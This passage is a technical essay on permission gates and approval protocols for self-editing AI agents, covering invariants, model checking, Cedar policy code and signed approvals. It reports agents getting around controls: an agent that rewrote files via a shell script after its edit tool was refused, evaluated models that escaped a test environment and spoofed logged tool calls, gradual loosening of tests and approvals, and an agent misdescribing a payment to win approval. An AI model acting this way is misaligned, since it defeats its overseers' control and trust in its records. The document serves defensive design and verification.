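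All the conditions on an effect must hold for the same *a*. Suppose a person gives approval 3 when a ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the person gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. If a gate checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8, both checks will pass, because approval 3 is live and approval 4 is for version 8. But no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling, and it can happen without any forgery.

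Recording requires approval to come first, then the log entry, then the effect. The edit that wrote "approved" to the log as soon as the prompt appeared would violate this order, and Joshi's practice of logging a call before the tool starts would help a harness satisfy it. The formula still holds if the agent can later delete the entry, so a harness also needs an append-only log. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) includes that requirement as an invariant in a formal model of a system that decides which agent actions to admit.

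The last invariant protects the other five. Zhang and Zhang list changes to the approval policy, sandbox, verifier and logging separately, because such a change can remove whatever made the original permission safe. They want these changes to go through an update path outside the agent's authority. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with a modest working version of this protection. Its agents may edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but always ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because a write to an agent's own configuration could alter its permissions.

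Guarded change does not ensure that the new gate is correct. A person can approve an edit after misjudging its effects, and the next payment may then violate binding. The other five conditions therefore need checking again after every edit, even a properly approved one.

### What a gate can enforce

Each of the six conditions forbids something. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called such a condition a safety property, meaning that "something will not happen". An example is "no payment runs without approval". A liveness property requires that something happen, such as "every approved payment eventually runs". "Safety" is a technical term here and has no direct connection with harm.

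Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs, σ an infinite run, and σᵢ its first *i* steps. (A run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever.)

- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ ∉ *P*, there is some *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every continuation β.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

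A safety property is thus violated at a definite moment, and nothing afterward can repair it. In the banking run, the violation occurred at 09:38:59, so the approval at 09:42 could not undo it. A liveness property can always still be satisfied, because the good event may happen later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deploy after the user agrees" combines the safety property "never deploy before the user agrees" with the liveness property "deploy eventually".

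Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explains that any safety property becomes an invariant if one adds variables that record enough of the past. A program can then check the property by looking only at its present state. For approvals, a harness can keep sets of those that people have given, those they have withdrawn, and those the agent has used. To prove an invariant, one shows that it holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. When an agent can edit its own harness, those steps include the edits, so a proof about the original code doesn't apply to the edited code unless it also covers the edit.

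Schneider used the term "execution monitor" for a gate that watches a run and stops bad actions, and he showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor's decisions can depend only on the steps taken so far. It cannot allow a bad beginning that later steps might redeem, because the run might stop there. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Together these requirements define a safety property.

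A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot ensure that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource, because it cannot stop time from passing. For the same reason, a gate can refuse an expired approval but cannot make a manager answer within the hour.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar result for agents that use tools. The theorem concerns a gate that decides before an irreversible action. The gate must be sound, so that no forbidden run gets through, and transparent, so that it never blocks or alters an action in a permitted run. It can be both only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognize the beginnings of permitted runs. A gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" in this way, because it cannot take back a payment while it waits for the confirmation, and blocking the payment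 would interfere with runs in which the confirmation was coming. It can enforce a rule that confirmation must come before payment. Similarly, it can enforce a requirement that the agent ask a human before acting, but not a requirement that it tell them afterwards.

The theorem assumes that the facts the gate relies on are correct. A gate can compare two payment amounts exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement. If a classifier model makes that judgement, Ray's guarantees become statistical, with a trade-off between missed violations and needless blocks.

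### Permitted work must still get done

A harness that refuses every protected action satisfies the first five invariants, because they constrain protected effects and it produces none. Schneider noted more generally that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy than intended also enforces the intended one, and that the strictest policy permits no runs. An editor is unlikely to block every protected action, since its task scores would collapse, but it might fix a failing approval test by making the harness refuse all payments above a certain amount.

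The contract that a harness must meet therefore needs a condition on the other side:

for every app(*a*, *x*, *d*) that nobody revokes, eff(*x*, *a*) eventually follows.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues use a safety contract that specifies which effects are permitted for each request and state. They count a program as fully correct only if it follows the contract and completes the permitted work. When they introduced a new way for permission to lapse, programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had optimized tended to leave permitted work undone, which a test for unauthorized effects alone would not have caught.

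Completion is a liveness property, so no gate can enforce it at runtime, and someone has to check it before an edit goes into use. *Anumati* (2026), which models how one agent consents to another's policies, includes conditions that the protocol never gets stuck after a policy update or a change in capabilities. *RECEIPT* (2026) models a protocol between an agent and a program that may exit at any moment. The model violates five of seven properties without the protocol's rules and none with them. *RECEIPT* also checks that useful actions, such as replying to a live program, stay reachable under the rules. This check is weaker than proving completion because it requires only that some run reaches each action, but it is enough to rule out a design that avoids every error by doing nothing.

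When people do not answer, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a reminder, a "safe default" or a graceful stop. For a protected effect, the only default compatible with the invariants is not to take the action.

### One approval for a batch of payments

The same guide recommends that a harness present five file writes together instead of one at a time. Most of the 15 approval systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about single commands or calls, which produces many prompts. An editor trying to save time could easily decide to batch them too.

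Suppose an accounts agent has two invoices to pay: *x*₁, $120 to a printer, and *x*₂, $9,500 to a consultancy. The original harness handles them in turn. The editor sees that the harness waits for a person twice, so it rewrites the loop that runs the tools. The new loop collects the waiting payments, calls the gate with the first one and, if the person approves, makes all the payments.

| Step | Before the edit | After the edit |
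|---|---|---|
| 1 | req(*x*₁) | req(*x*₁) |
| 2 | app(*a*₁, *x*₁, *d*) | app(*a*₁, *x*₁, *d*) |
| 3 | log(*a*₁, *x*₁) | log(*a*₁, *x*₁) |
| 4 | pass(*x*₁, *a*₁) | pass(*x*₁, *a*₁) |
| 5 | eff(*x*₁, *a*₁) | eff(*x*₁, *a*₁) |
| 6 | req(*x*₂) | eff(*x*₂, *a*₁) |
| 7 | app(*a*₂, *x*₂, *d*) | |
| 8 | log(*a*₂, *x*₂) | |
| 9 | pass(*x*₂, *a*₂) | |
| 10 | eff(*x*₂, *a*₂) | |

Step 6 of the new trace breaks four invariants. The gate issued no decision on *x*₂ (mediation), the approval *a*₁ names *x*₁ (binding), step 5 had already used that approval (single use), and the log has no entry for *x*₂ (recording). Freshness holds, since *a*₁ has not expired or been withdrawn. Whether the edit also broke guarded change depends on what counts as the gate. The editor changed only the loop around the gate, so a rule that protects just the gate's file would have allowed the edit.

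A tidier edit could call the gate for each payment and log each one, citing *a*₁ every time. The trace would then satisfy mediation and the log would look complete, but binding and single use would still fail. Recording would also fail, because the log entry for *x*₂ cites an approval that the person gave only for *x*₁.

This trace was easy to write because the flaw was already known. A model checker finds such traces automatically. The usual one is TLC, which checks specifications written in TLA+, a language that Lamport developed for describing systems mathematically. *AgentRFC* (2026), which applies TLA+ to agent protocols, describes a specification as a condition Init on the starting state, a relation Next that lists the possible steps, and the invariants. TLC explores every state that a finite version of the system can reach. If a state violates an invariant, TLC returns a shortest path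 to it.

In a simplified model of the accounts agent, the original harness pays *x* under *a* only if

*x* ∈ waiting ∧ ⟨*a*, *x*⟩ ∈ approved ∧ *a* ∉ revoked ∧ *a* ∉ used.

The edited harness has two steps instead. It opens a batch under *a* if *a* approves something and nobody has revoked it. While a batch is open, it may pay anything in the waiting set. If "paid" is the set of pairs ⟨*a*, *x*⟩ for payments made, the binding invariant is simply paid ⊆ approved. TLC would find this path:

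1. Both payments are waiting, and "approved" and "paid" are empty.
2. The person approves the printer's invoice, so approved = {⟨*a*₁, *x*₁⟩}.
3. The harness opens a batch under *a*₁.
4. The harness pays the consultancy, so paid = {⟨*a*₁, *x*₂⟩}, which is not a subset of "approved".

The person agreed to $120, and the first payment from the account is $9,500. The table above did not include that order of payments, but the model allows any order and TLC tries them all.

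TLC normally stops at the first violation, so *AgentRFC* runs it separately for each invariant and gets one counterexample for each violation. For the accounts agent, a separate run on freshness would find a case the table missed. The person approves the printer's invoice, the batch opens, the person withdraws the approval, and the harness pays anyway because it checks approval only when the batch opens. The model needs one more variable to express this as a condition on the current state. That variable is the set of payments made after their approval was withdrawn, which must stay empty.

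Approvals can still be batched. *Metis* (2026) describes a harness that settles every open question in a batch before the first effect begins. If the accounts agent did the same, listing both payments in full on one screen with a separate approval for each, it would interrupt the person only once, and binding and single use would still hold. The second approval would wait while the first payment ran, so the gate would still need to check freshness before each payment.

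A clean result from TLC has two limits. First, it covers only the sizes that someone chose to model. *Anumati* checked up to three policy versions, two capability versions and four consent events, and notes that this is not a proof for larger numbers. Fernandez checked two agents, four capabilities and three resources. Small models are often enough to find faults of this kind, as two payments were here. The second limit, which matters more for self-editing agents, is that TLC checks only the model. If nobody updates the model after an edit, the check can keep passing even though the harness has changed. *RECEIPT* partly addresses this with tests on real processes, which reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders when the researchers removed the rule against them.

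### What the trace leaves out

An approval looks the same in the trace whether the person studied the invoice for ten minutes or clicked without reading. No condition on events can therefore detect what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", in which too many prompts lead people to click by reflex.

Strict binding may require more approvals, because every exact effect needs its own decision. In the benchmark of *Beyond OAuth* (2026), 44 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 at least five. If a user asks an agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance", call-by-call approval makes the user confirm the balance and then the computed amount, neither of which the user specified. The system in *Beyond OAuth* instead has the user approve the task description once, then checks that each value is consistent with it. That saves the user work,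 but the system has to decide whether a payment follows from a sentence, which is much harder than comparing two numbers. For rare and irreversible effects, the extra prompt seems worthwhile.

Effects that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. An agent with permission to read a file and send a message can leak the file. Zhang and Zhang exclude such flows from their theorem, along with whether an action serves the user's intent. Schneider gives a more fundamental reason why a monitor cannot exactly enforce the rule "no secret leaks". Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a single trace does not contain that information.

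Finally, the contract may be wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) separates proof that a system follows its contract from evidence that the contract describes safe situations. If nobody listed changing an employee's bank details as a protected effect, an agent could redirect the payroll without violating any invariant.

### A record of the controls in force

Anyone who checks an old trace needs to know which gate and which rules applied at the time. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record that would work for any product and covers eight components of a harness, including its tools, sandbox, permission model and logging. It treats the sandbox and the permission model separately because each can fail while the other works. A properly isolated process can still delete files in its own workspace without permission,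 and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

The proposal calls for five records: what ships in a release, which parts may change, the configuration when a run begins, every material change during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the model that the harness runs, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The entry for each material change gives the old and new values, who requested the change, who authorized it, how long it was in force, and whether anyone reversed it. An auditor could test guarded change directly against these entries.

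Gertler and colleagues are especially concerned with losses of control that build up over several edits, which they call "progressive envelope degradation". An agent might first loosen a test so that unfinished work passes, then let a new tool write data, and finally switch off the approval step for that tool. Someone who saw only one of these changes might not realize how much control had been lost, and a snapshot taken at release would not show the pattern.

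To illustrate the format, they filled it in for Claude Code from public documentation. The fields for the release were fairly easy to complete. Claude Code does not itself produce any of the three records for individual runs, but its session logs and permission events could be used to partly reconstruct the changes.

An agent that can disable an approval could also leave that change out of the record, a weakness shared by any report that a system writes about itself. The paper therefore recommends writing entries where the agent cannot reach them and comparing them with independent observations of the configuration. It cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which models under evaluation broke out of their test environment. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had spoofed some tool calls, so the recorded commands differed from the ones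 that ran.

No law yet requires such a record. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logging for high-risk systems but sets no common format for harnesses. Gertler and colleagues expect the pressure to disclose to come from benchmark leaderboards, which would require it for entry, and from large institutions, which would require it before buying.

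## Writing permission rules as policy code

The permission gate can enforce an invariant only after someone writes it as rules. Claude Code and similar agents keep those rules in a settings file, as short patterns that match a tool's name and sometimes its arguments. The alternative, policy as code, is to write them in a separate language that software can analyse. This is particularly useful for a self-editing agent because, before an edit to the rules takes effect, a program can check whether it would permit anything new.

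### How Claude Code decides whether to ask

A session of Claude Code runs in one of six permission modes, which Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* describes:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| `default` (Manual) | File reads in the working directories and a few other harmless actions |
| `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and common file commands |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that a classifier approves, where one is available |
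| `auto` | Everything, subject to the classifier's checks |
| `dontAsk` | File reads and pre-approved tools; the harness refuses whatever would have needed a prompt |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything, with a short list of exceptions |

Developers add allow, ask and deny rules on top of the mode. A rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern in parentheses, so `Bash(git push *)` matches shell commands that begin with "git push". The gate checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and the first match decides, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions*.

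Suppose one rule asks about every push and another allows pushes to a documentation branch. Claude Code will still ask before pushing to the documentation branch, because ask rules take precedence over allow rules, however narrow the allow rule is. Docker's agent checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask, according to Docker's *Permissions*, so it would allow the push without asking. A team that copied these rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent would lose the checkpoint for that branch.

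An ask rule applies in every mode. Even `bypassPermissions` still pauses for approval, and `dontAsk` denies the call. The mode is a weaker safeguard because the user can change it during a session.

The user's answer to a confirmation prompt can also create a rule. For many shell commands, the prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again", which, according to Claude Code Docs, permanently saves an allow rule for the whole repository. This is convenient for running tests, but the approval is no longer limited to one command and can cover any number of later ones. For a file edit, the equivalent answer lasts only until the session ends.

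### A rule that guarded the wrong folder

Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes a project with two repositories, one for code and one for training material. Each had a folder called `content`. To keep the agent out of the folder in the code repository, the team committed this deny rule there:

`Edit(./content/**)`

The rule failed even though it looks right. Claude Code treats a path that begins with `./` as relative to the current directory, not to the repository that holds the settings file. The session started in the code repository and then moved to the other repository to work, so the path now referred to a folder there. The rule blocked the folder that the agent was supposed to edit and no longer protected the one it was written for. A rule against reading the code repository's secrets file had the same fault.

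The agent told Bell Main that the edit tool had been refused, but it made the same changes anyway with a script in the shell. Claude Code applies its file rules to its own file tools and to the shell commands it recognizes, but not to a script that opens files itself, so blocking such a script requires a sandbox.

The obvious repair was to drop the dot, which would anchor the path to the session's primary working directory. Bell Main held off because that directory depends on where a session starts, and the trouble had begun with a session that started in one place and worked in another. The repair became a separate task with tests for the root folder, a subfolder and the other repository. An agent that edits its harness to run sessions in a different folder could change which paths a rule covers without editing any rule.

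Symbolic links cause a similar problem. Course slides from UT Austin describe a path that is inside a repository but leads to a file outside it. Claude Code applies a deny rule if either the link or its target matches, and an allow rule only if both do. Patterns for commands are harder to get right. Claude Code Docs call patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", since there are many ways to write the same command.

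### Cedar and Rego

Before policy languages, programmers mostly wrote permission checks into the application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small to-do application in which one function contains nested tests for whether the user is an administrator, the list's owner, a reader or an editor. A programmer can easily leave out a "not", an auditor has to read the program to find the rules, and changing the rules requires changing the program. With policy as code, the function makes one fixed call to an authorization engine, and the rules are kept outside the application.

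Cedar is an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for this purpose. A request to Cedar has four parts: a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context, which holds other facts such as the time. Each policy either permits or forbids the requests that match it. Cedar's documentation gives the decision procedure:

1. If any forbid policy applies, the answer is Deny.
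2. Otherwise, if any permit policy applies, the answer is Allow.
3. If no policy applies, the answer is Deny.

Rearranging Cedar policies cannot change a decision. The language has no loops and its policies have no side effects, so every evaluation finishes. Developers can also write a schema that lists the kinds of principal and resource, the actions, and the facts that come with each. A validator then rejects any policy with a misspelled attribute or a comparison between a date and a number.

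Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, is the best-known alternative. It derives from Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Cutler and colleagues measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications, though most of the researchers worked at AWS and they chose the examples themselves. Speed matters little when an agent is about to wait for a person. Cedar's more important advantage is that they left out features so that a solver could analyse any policy exactly. They knew of no earlier authorization language with that property.

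### A deployment policy and two requests

To require approval for deployments, a developer could begin with this schema, in which the question mark means that a request may come without an approval:

```
entity Agent;
entity Service { tier: String };

action deploy appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Service],
  context: {
    build: String,
    now: Long,
    approval?: {
      service: Service,
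      build: String,
      expires: Long,
      live: Bool
    }
  }
};
```

Here "build" is a fingerprint of the exact version to deploy, times are in minutes since midnight, and "live" is true if nobody has withdrawn or used the approval. Two policies are enough:

```
// Policy 1: agents may deploy.
permit (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"deploy",
  resource
);

// Policy 2: but only with a valid approval.
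forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"deploy",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.service == resource &&
  context.approval.build == context.build &&
  context.now <= context.approval.expires &&
  context.approval.live
};
```

The conditions correspond to binding, freshness and single use. Suppose a user approves build 7f3a for the shop's website until 15:00 (minute 900). At 14:50 the agent asks to deploy that build. In a second case, the agent fixes one more bug after the approval and asks to deploy the new build, 91c2, under the same approval.

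| | Request for 7f3a | Request for 91c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Policy 1 apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Approval present, for this service? | Yes | Yes |
| Approved build = requested build? | 7f3a = 7f3a, yes | 7f3a = 91c2, no |
| Not expired? | 890 ≤ 900, yes | not evaluated |
| Live? | Yes | not evaluated |
| Does Policy 2 forbid the request? | No | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

A permission gate also needs a third outcome, waiting for a person's approval, but Cedar returns only Allow or Deny. The harness can add this outcome because Cedar's response identifies the policies that determined the decision. When Policy 2 causes a denial, the harness can ask the user to confirm and, if the user approves, resubmit the request with the approval attached.

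An editor simplifying the policy could easily mistake the line `context has approval` for clutter and remove it. If a request then arrives without an approval, Cedar cannot evaluate the next line, which refers to that approval, and produces an error. Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, so it ignores Policy 2. Policy 1 still applies, and the deployment goes ahead.

Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because one faulty policy could shut down an entire application if errors led to refusal. According to Cedar's security guide, the validator catches this mistake, so an edit should never go live without passing validation. The harness can also read the errors that Cedar reports and refuse the action itself. Alternatively, the developer can repeat the conditions in Policy 1, where an error removes the permission instead of the prohibition. Policy 2 is still worth keeping in that case,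 because it applies if someone later adds a broader permit.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Write ⟦*P*⟧ for the set of requests that a policy set *P* permits. When an editor proposes a new version, the question is whether

⟦*P*_new⟧ ⊆ ⟦*P*_old⟧,

or, put the other way round, whether any request exists that the new version permits and the old one denies. Cedar comes with a compiler that turns both versions into a logical formula and hands it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the new version grants nothing new. If they do exist, the tool converts them into a concrete request as a counterexample.

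Suppose the editor notices that the agent waits for a person even when it deploys to a test service. It adds one condition to Policy 2, before the "unless":

`when { resource.tier == "production" }`

The diff adds a condition and removes nothing, so it may look like a tightening. Let *A* stand for "the request has a valid approval" and *T* for "the service's tier is production". Policy 1 applies to every deployment that the schema allows, so only Policy 2 matters:

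- The old version allows a deployment if *A*.
- The new version allows a deployment if *A* ∨ ¬*T*.
- The new version allows it and the old one denies it if (*A* ∨ ¬*T*) ∧ ¬*A*, which simplifies to ¬*A* ∧ ¬*T*.

Any request with no approval and a tier that is any text except "production" satisfies the last formula, so the solver might return a deployment of build 91c2 to a service whose tier is "prod". A person reading that counterexample would see that test services no longer need approval, as intended. They would also see a danger that the diff doesn't show, which is that the agent can now deploy without approval to any live service labelled "prod".

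The solver also checks the opposite direction by looking for a request that the old version allows and the new one denies. Such a request would have to satisfy *A* ∧ *T* ∧ ¬*A*, which is impossible, so the new version is strictly more permissive. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of the same mistake involving discounts. After someone adds a minimum quantity to the exception for limited-edition goods, the policy allows an order for 73 of them that the old version would have blocked.

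AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that compares two versions of a policy set and classifies the new one as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version permits something the other denies. A self-improvement loop could accept equivalent rewrites and send more permissive and incomparable ones to a person, along with the counterexample. Less permissive versions need attention too, because they can block permitted work. In AWS's example, a developer splits a photo application's policy into three that look equivalent to the original, but the comparison shows that owners can no longer see their own private photos.

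Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss the gradual loss of control that worries Gertler and colleagues. Cedar can also compare each version with a fixed upper limit, itself written as a Cedar policy. The limit would permit a deployment only if it had a valid approval, and no later version could permit anything the limit forbids. Cedar's command-line tool has an "implies" command for this check.

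The comparison's developers proved in Lean, a proof checker, that a clean result holds for every well-formed request and that every reported difference is real. *SymCert* extends the proof to the step that converts the solver's answer back into a request. By contrast, the model checker in the previous section covered only two payments at a time. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, encoding and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average. But the analysis compares decisions about single requests, not sequences of them. Cedar keeps no memory between requests, so it cannot detect that two payments cited the same approval unless something outside it sets "live" to false after the first.

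### Having a model write the policy

Few people want to write Cedar by hand, and a model can produce a policy that looks plausible and is wrong. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, use the solver to check the model's work. Their system starts from requirements in ordinary language and has a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approve a series of small pieces, each of which expresses one requirement. From these it calculates two kinds of boundary. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that the policy must not exceed. The model then writes a policy *P*, and for each type of request the solver checks that

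floor ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧ ⊆ ceiling.

If a check fails, the model gets the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, then tries again. The floor serves the same purpose as the earlier condition that approved work must still get done.

The researchers tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements that each had a correct reference policy. Its policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the policy directly. They also tested both methods on requirements from real projects in healthcare, education and conference management, where each method had to write the schema as well. AutoCedar decided 268 of 316 test requests correctly, compared with 109 for direct generation.

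Three of the 200 runs did not finish, and 19 produced a wrong policy. All 19 had passed every check, because the floor or the ceiling was wrong. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied, so the errors mostly granted too much access. Using the solver moved the risk from writing the policy to approving the floor and ceiling. It is still unclear how well people would do this, because the study does not evaluate human reviewers and its 200 requirements are more explicit than real documents tend to be.

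Some mistakes happen even earlier, in the schema. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a band that shares an album with its members. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the error. An approval schema could have the same flaw if it records that a request is "approved" but not what the person approved.

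*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to turn an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a written policy into Cedar rules. One model drafts the rules, Cedar's tools check them for errors and contradictions, and other models judge whether the rules match the text. The researchers applied this to an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had programmed 23 of those rules by hand. When the researchers replayed 49 recorded runs in which users had tried to manipulate an agent protected by the handwritten rules, the Cedar policies blocked 42. The other seven contained no attempt to write to a record.

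This shows broad coverage, but it doesn't show that the policy is correct. In ordinary tasks under the same handwritten rules, Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to write anything, and a policy that refused all writes would have scored slightly higher. Many of the blocks may have been right, since the rules that fired most often required a confirmation that the recorded users had not given. The study did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under these policies. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules lead developers to turn off the protection.

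### Facts, calls and an unchanged policy

Cedar bases its decisions on the facts in the request, which it cannot check. AWS distinguishes between a customer's membership level, which comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, and the size of an order, which the model supplies. An approval, like the membership level, should come from a source the model cannot alter. If the harness builds the approval record from a variable that the agent's code can set, an edit to that code can satisfy Policy 2 with no person involved.

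Mondl and colleagues' published rules show how much can depend on such facts. One rule requires "explicit confirmation of the exact intended content" before the agent writes to a medical record. Cedar checks only a single true-or-false value, which the harness sets to true when the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. The value covers freshness to some extent, because the confirmation must be in the user's latest message, but it doesn't cover binding, because nothing ties the confirmation to the content of the write.

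Omitting a fact can defeat a rule just as a false fact can. The rule on writes blocks them if the confirmation value is false or absent, but the rule that limits a session to one patient applies only if the harness supplies a record of the session. If an edit made the harness stop supplying this record, the first rule would still block unconfirmed writes, but the agent could read a second patient's file. Default deny would not prevent this, because a general permit allows whatever no other rule forbids.

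The policy also has no effect unless something calls it. According to Cedar's guide, the application must request a decision before each operation and then act on it. The batch-payment edit from the previous section changed only the loop around the gate, so the harness checked one invoice and paid two. If those rules had been written in Cedar, the comparison tool would have correctly reported the old and new policies as equivalent.

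*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's agent CUGA checks whether the code that the model has just written uses any tool on a list and, if it does, pauses for human approval. In the demonstration, a reworded request to delete every customer contact gets past an earlier filter, but this pause catches the resulting database command. With the whole policy system on, the open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 82% of a set of business tasks, up from 49%. However, the researchers attribute the gains to other kinds of policy, such as step-by-step instructions, and they did not test how often the approval step catches what it should. A new tool that does the same job under another name would need its own entry on the list.

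AWS puts the policy check outside the agent, in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call by default and checks each one against the Cedar policies, so an edit to the agent's loop cannot remove the check from calls that go through the gateway. An edit that gives the agent another route to the same tool would still bypass the check.

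## Tying a person's approval to one exact action

A harness can get a person's approval and then do something the person never agreed to. Policy code doesn't prevent this, because ordinary harness code usually writes the confirmation prompt and acts on the answer. Suppose an editor finds that users are slow to approve payments because the prompt lists every argument, so it replaces the list with a one-line summary written by the model. Another edit makes the agent look up the invoice again just before paying, to pick up any late fees. The agent still asks for approval after both edits, but the summary can misstate the action, and the extra lookup can lead the agent to pay $150 when the person approved $120.

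Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar of banks. The code that a customer enters for a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

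### From a tool call to a signed approval

The study's reference design, Agent Step-Up, places a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. A call that needs approval goes through six steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the call as a canonical description, which has one fixed form however the agent wrote the call. It sorts the fields, makes file paths absolute, and rejects any argument that the tool doesn't declare. The agent's own explanation is not part of the description.
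2. It computes a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
3. It stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. It builds the confirmation prompt from the stored description and shows it on the user's phone.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that commits to the hash, using a private key that the agent cannot reach.
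6. When the agent comes back with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call.

If Δ is the description, the hash is

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

where JCS is a standard for writing structured data in exactly one way and SHA-256 is a common hash function. The phone signs

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({tag, *h*, id, *n*, *g*})),

where the tag is a fixed label, id is the reference number, *n* is a random value, and *g* is the hash of any standing permission that the user grants at the same time. The reference number and the random value tie the signature to one request, so two identical payments need two signatures.

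Take the $120 payment to the printer. A much shortened description might be:

```
{"amount_cents":12000,"currency":"USD","payee":"printer-01","tool":"pay"}
```

The agent could have put the payee first or added spaces, and the description would be the same. The user sees "$120.00 to printer-01" and approves. The edited harness then looks up the invoice again, finds a $30 late fee, and submits the call with the new amount. (The hash values below are invented.)

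| | Approved call | Resubmitted call |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in cents | 12000 | 15000 |
| Hash of the call | 6d02… | b7f9… |
| Hash that the user signed | 6d02… | 6d02… |
| Match? | Yes | No |
| Result | The gateway pays $120 | The gateway refuses |

If the late fee is genuine, the agent can ask for approval again, this time for $150. If the agent sends only the reference number, the gateway pays $120, because it takes the amount from its own copy. A harness that had stored only "approved: yes" would have paid $150.

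The amount is in whole cents because programming languages can write the same decimal number differently, which changes the hash. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a similar design, but it writes decimals the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues tried five decimals, and a checker in another programming language would get a different hash for three of them. The mismatch would block a payment that the user had approved, which is still an error, though a safer one than allowing a payment the user had not approved.

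### Seven properties and three assumptions

Binding is one of seven properties that the study requires of an approval. The last column of the table below gives examples, not taken from the study, of harness edits that would break each property.

| Property | What it requires | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing under the agent's control can read, forge, answer or replay an approval | The harness accepts a "yes" from a chat that the agent can write in |
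| Effect binding | The signed hash matches the call that runs | The harness looks up the amount again after approval |
| Freshness and single use | An approval expires and covers one execution | A retry reuses the last approval |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the prompt from the description, and different calls look different | A model's summary replaces the arguments |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can verify the signature | The harness keeps a plain "approved" flag instead |
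| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the user left open | "Allow similar" stops comparing payees |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot get a yes by asking over and over | The harness asks again after each refusal |

For trusted rendering, the gateway lists every recipient in the title of the prompt, makes invisible characters visible, and shows each value as the tool will receive it. The agent's explanation goes in a closed box and is labeled as possibly false.

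The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. Tamarin covers an unlimited number of sessions, unlike the small models that TLC explores. Their model treats the agent as an attacker that chooses every call, writes any explanation, and sees everything the gateway returns. Rewriting the harness can't let the agent do anything on its side that the model doesn't already allow, so the proof still holds after any edit that leaves the gateway unchanged.

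All 53 statements that the researchers tested came out as expected, including those that should fail for weaker designs. For the full design, Tamarin proved that each approval leads to at most one execution, with no further assumptions. The proof that a person approved whatever ran depends on three hypotheses:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the prompt, not from the agent's explanation.
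- Only the owner of the phone can register the first key for an account.
- The page that requests the signature shows the prompt that belongs to the hash. Phones don't display what they sign in readable form, so the user has to trust the page.

Removing any one of these hypotheses let Tamarin find a way around the approval. Without the first, for example, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the phone's owner agrees. The signature is still valid for the real payment. It proves which call the phone signed, but not that the owner understood it. The Tamarin model leaves out expiry times.

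### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

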